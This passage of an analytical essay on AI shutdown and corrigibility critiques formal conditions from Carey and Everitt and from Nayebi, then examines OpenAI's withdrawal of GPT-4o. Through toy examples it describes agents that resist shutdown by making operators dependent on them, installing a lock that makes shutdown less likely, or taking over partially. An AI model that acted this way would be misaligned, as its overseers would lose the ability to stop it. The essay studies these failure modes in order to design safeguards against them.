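If the whole run has to be worth at least 0, Absorb passes because the 10 units from period 1 outweigh the damage afterwards. Absorb fails if the run has to be worth at least as much as a city would have earned without ever having the agent, which is 6 units a period, or 12 in all. But it would pass even that test if it yielded 20 units in period 1, since the run would then be worth 20 − 6 = 14. Any requirement on the whole run lets the agent make up for a bad aftermath with good work beforehand. Designers can only prevent this by applying the requirement to the aftermath alone.

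Comparing how the city does after shutdown with how it would have done without the agent seems closest to the idea of dependence, but nobody can observe the second outcome. If the city would have bought better equipment without the agent and earned 8 in period 2, then Keep fails the requirement too, even though its operators are fully practised. Designers could use similar cities instead, as long as those cities hadn't come to depend on agents of their own.

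The controller meets every version of the requirement, even though it leaves people unable to run the network themselves. Designers who want to protect that ability would have to measure it separately, for example by counting only what people can do without anything the agent has built.

Caution also uses an average, so good outcomes can offset bad ones. If the aftermath of shutdown were worth −600 one time in a hundred and 8 otherwise, the average would be 1.92 and the agent would pass. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to risk.

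### People who change their minds

An agent that does what people want now may get in their way if they later want something else. Carey and Everitt formalise non-obstruction, an earlier idea that tests for this. They change the human's utility function, along with her behaviour, and check whether she still does at least as well with the agent's policy as she would if the agent shut down. The agent is non-obstructive if this holds for every change in a given set.

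In one example, a chatbot distorts its user's request, works out what she really wants and does the opposite of what she asks. This chatbot shuts down whenever she would want it to. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, it would still do the opposite of what she asked, giving her a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it shut down.

They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant. This result does not involve caution, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable.

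Dependence makes the agent's policy look better relative to early shutdown. Under Keep, the city averages 16.5 with the agent's policy and would get 15 if the agent always shut down early, a difference of 1.5. Under Absorb, the figures are 18.4 and 4, a difference of 14.4. If the aftermath were −600, the city would average −41 under Absorb, but that would still be 549 more than if the agent always shut down early.

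We could instead compare the outcomes with those in a city that never switched the agent on. People who change their minds and ask for early shutdown get 15 under Keep and 4 under Absorb, compared with 12 if they had never had the agent. By this standard, Absorb obstructs them and Keep doesn't.

### Meeting the requirement by preventing shutdown

Caution depends on what would happen if the agent shut down in every case, however rarely people would actually ask it to. The agent therefore can't meet this requirement by making shutdown less likely.

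This also deals with the selection effect that misled the neutral agent. Overseers stopped that agent only in the 10 per cent of cases where a replacement was ready, so it expected an aftermath worth 5. If it shut down in every case, the average aftermath would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−6) = −4.9, so Absorb would fail a requirement that the aftermath be worth at least 0.

A requirement that covers only the shutdowns that actually happen would be dangerous, because an agent could meet it by preventing shutdown. Suppose designers allow a harmful aftermath in at most 1 per cent of runs. Absorb breaks this rule because early shutdown happens in 10 per cent of runs, but the agent could comply by installing a lock that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 1 per cent. If the lock takes 1 unit of output in period 1, an expected-utility maximiser with truncated utility gets 18.9 from Absorb with the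 lock and 13.5 from Keep, so it would install the lock.

Even the safer version lets the agent avoid shutdown by making people dependent on it, up to a limit. For example, a partial takeover might yield 8.5 units a period, lower the aftermath from 6 to exactly 0 and reduce the chance of early shutdown from 50 to 30 per cent. This meets the requirement, and the same maximiser prefers it to Keep by 14.45 to 13.5, although it produces less per period.

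A neutral agent with truncated utility would refuse this partial takeover because it lowers output. The requirement would also stop it from choosing Absorb. The agent would gain nothing by continuing after the shutdown signal, unlike the neutral agent that counts the aftermath. Putting the aftermath in a requirement instead of the utility function therefore avoids much of the conflict between protecting people and obeying them.

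The requirement can still conflict with obeying the shutdown signal if something goes wrong. Suppose most of the operators resign during period 1, so that early shutdown would lead to an aftermath of −6 whatever the agent does. If the requirement also covers how the agent responds to the signal, obeying would violate it and carrying on wouldn't. The agent would again have a reason to avoid shutdown, this time because of the requirement rather than its utility function.

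Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. They prove that it produces a shutdown-instructable agent if some policy meets all three conditions. After the resignations, or in a city that already depended on an earlier agent, there may be no such policy, and designers would have to decide which condition to relax. They should relax caution if people need to be able to stop the agent.

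They also acknowledge that vigilance and caution are defined by the human's true utility, and that designers who could write that down could simply build an agent to maximise it. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the utility function, but an agent that wrongly valued the aftermath under Absorb at 1 would calculate that it had met the requirement. They suggest that measures of whether an agent's effects are small or reversible could stand in for caution without a full account of what people value.

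They also point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network might be dangerous, and that shutdown should ideally include responsibly returning control to people. If the water agent could retrain the operators during shutdown, even Absorb might meet the requirement. But overseers who suspected a fault would have to leave the agent in charge until the training was finished.

### Ranking safety above the task

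In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi handles conflicts between five objectives by ranking them, with the agent's task last. The agent adds up its weighted scores on all five, and the weights are so uneven that the task can never outweigh the safety objectives. If the task score stays between −*B* and *B*, and *c* is the smallest penalty for breaking the low-impact objective, that objective needs more than 2*B*/*c* times the task's weight. With *B* at 10 and *c* at 0.1, it needs more than 200 times the task's weight. If shutdown could do 600 units of damage, *B* rises to 600 and the objective needs more than 12,000 times the task's weight.

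| Objective, from highest to lowest | What raises or lowers the score | Does it register lapsed skills? |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval before acting | No, if people approve each step |
| Switch access | Whether the off-switch still works | No |
| Truthfulness | Whether everything the agent says is true | Only if it makes false statements about them |
| Low impact | Changes to a chosen set of measures | Only if one of the measures covers them |
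| Task | Useful work, and the outcome of shutdown | Yes, but with the least weight |

The outcome of shutdown counts only in the bottom row, so a worse aftermath can't give the agent a reason to override the people it defers to. But this also makes the agent treat dependence much as an ordinary maximiser does. If Keep and Absorb have the same safety scores and the overseers would approve either, the agent chooses Absorb by 18.4 to 16.5.

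The low-impact objective is the most likely to register dependence. The agent loses points for changing any chosen measure from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing at that step. One measure Nayebi suggests is the chance that someone switches the agent off within a set number of steps. However, the formula uses the highest chance people could achieve if they tried, which doesn't fall when they become reluctant to switch it off.

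Designers could add a measure of how well the operators can run the network alone, but its effect would depend on what happens when the agent does nothing. If the pumps stop, the operators have to step in and get some practice, so taking over their work counts as a change. If the pumps keep running and the operators need drills to stay in practice, their skills lapse unless the agent acts. The agent then loses points for organising drills but not for letting the skills lapse.

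An earlier version of the paper used the current state of the world as its baseline. Any lapse would then count against the agent, but so would any improvement.

Slow changes are another problem, because each one may incur only a very small penalty. Nayebi offers two ways to handle such penalties. Rounding every penalty up to a minimum size would discourage even a gradual loss of skills, whereas ignoring penalties below a threshold would let skills fade a little at a time. The paper also describes a "control meter" that rises when the agent takes risky actions. The meter could represent growing dependence, but it is used in the proofs and isn't part of the agent's score.

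The deference objective could even encourage dependence. The agent earns a point each time it waits for approval. If it earns nothing for deference once it is off, it gets more points by running longer. It runs for an average of 1.9 periods under Absorb and 1.5 under Keep. Because deference has far more weight than the task, the agent might give up output to make people depend on it. Designers could prevent this by awarding the same point for every period after a requested shutdown. Unlike the compensation in utility indifference, this award wouldn't rise as the aftermath got worse.

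Nayebi proves that the design approximately works over many steps, even with small errors in learning and planning. The proof assumes that each safety margin exceeds 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one, and *M* is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The margin for low impact can't exceed that objective's own weight, and the ranking makes *M* more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ has to be below one tenth. Dependence builds up over months or years, and an agent with such a low γ would give almost no weight to effects that far ahead.

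The proof that people benefit also uses Carey and Everitt's caution condition, but applies it to the world before the agent acted. In the water network, shutdown at that point would be safe whether the agent went on to choose Keep or Absorb, so the condition no longer stops the agent from becoming indispensable. The multi-step definition of benefit compares the agent's average results with immediate shutdown at the start, and Absorb meets it because it averages 18.4, against 12 for shutdown.

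### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. A spokesperson explained that users would no longer have to pick a model for each task, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. Users complained about broken workflows and the loss of a model they liked. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, according to posts quoted by Willison (2025).

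Altman wrote in another post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that suddenly withdrawing models "that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o within a day because of the effects of withdrawing it. There is no evidence that GPT-4o tried to bring this about. The withdrawal was also milder than a full shutdown, since developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

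On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that newer models had improved personalities and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some business and education customers kept access within custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Three days before the February removal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were trying to recreate the model for themselves.

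Complaints and usage figures would not have been enough to score this aftermath. Complaints come from people who speak up, and those who would suffer most may be a small share of users. Suppose one user in a thousand lost 100 units from the withdrawal and everyone else gained 1. The average gain would be about 0.9, so the withdrawal would satisfy the caution requirement despite harming that small group.

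A useful score would also have to separate dependence from the loss of a good tool. A writer might finish a piece in two hours with GPT-4o and five hours without any model, while a similar writer who never used one takes four. Two of the three extra hours come from losing the model's help, and one comes from having relied on it. If GPT-5 lets her finish in three hours, she is worse off than before GPT-4o was withdrawn but better off than if she had never used a model.

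Attachment to a model would be harder to measure. Researchers would need to find out whether people had let other relationships lapse, and follow those people long enough to tell brief disappointment from lasting harm.

The result would also depend on how much time people had to prepare. In August 2025, users lost the model overnight, but they had six months to try its successors before February 2026. If overseers shut down an agent because they suspect a serious fault, the people who rely on it will probably get as little warning as ChatGPT users did in August.
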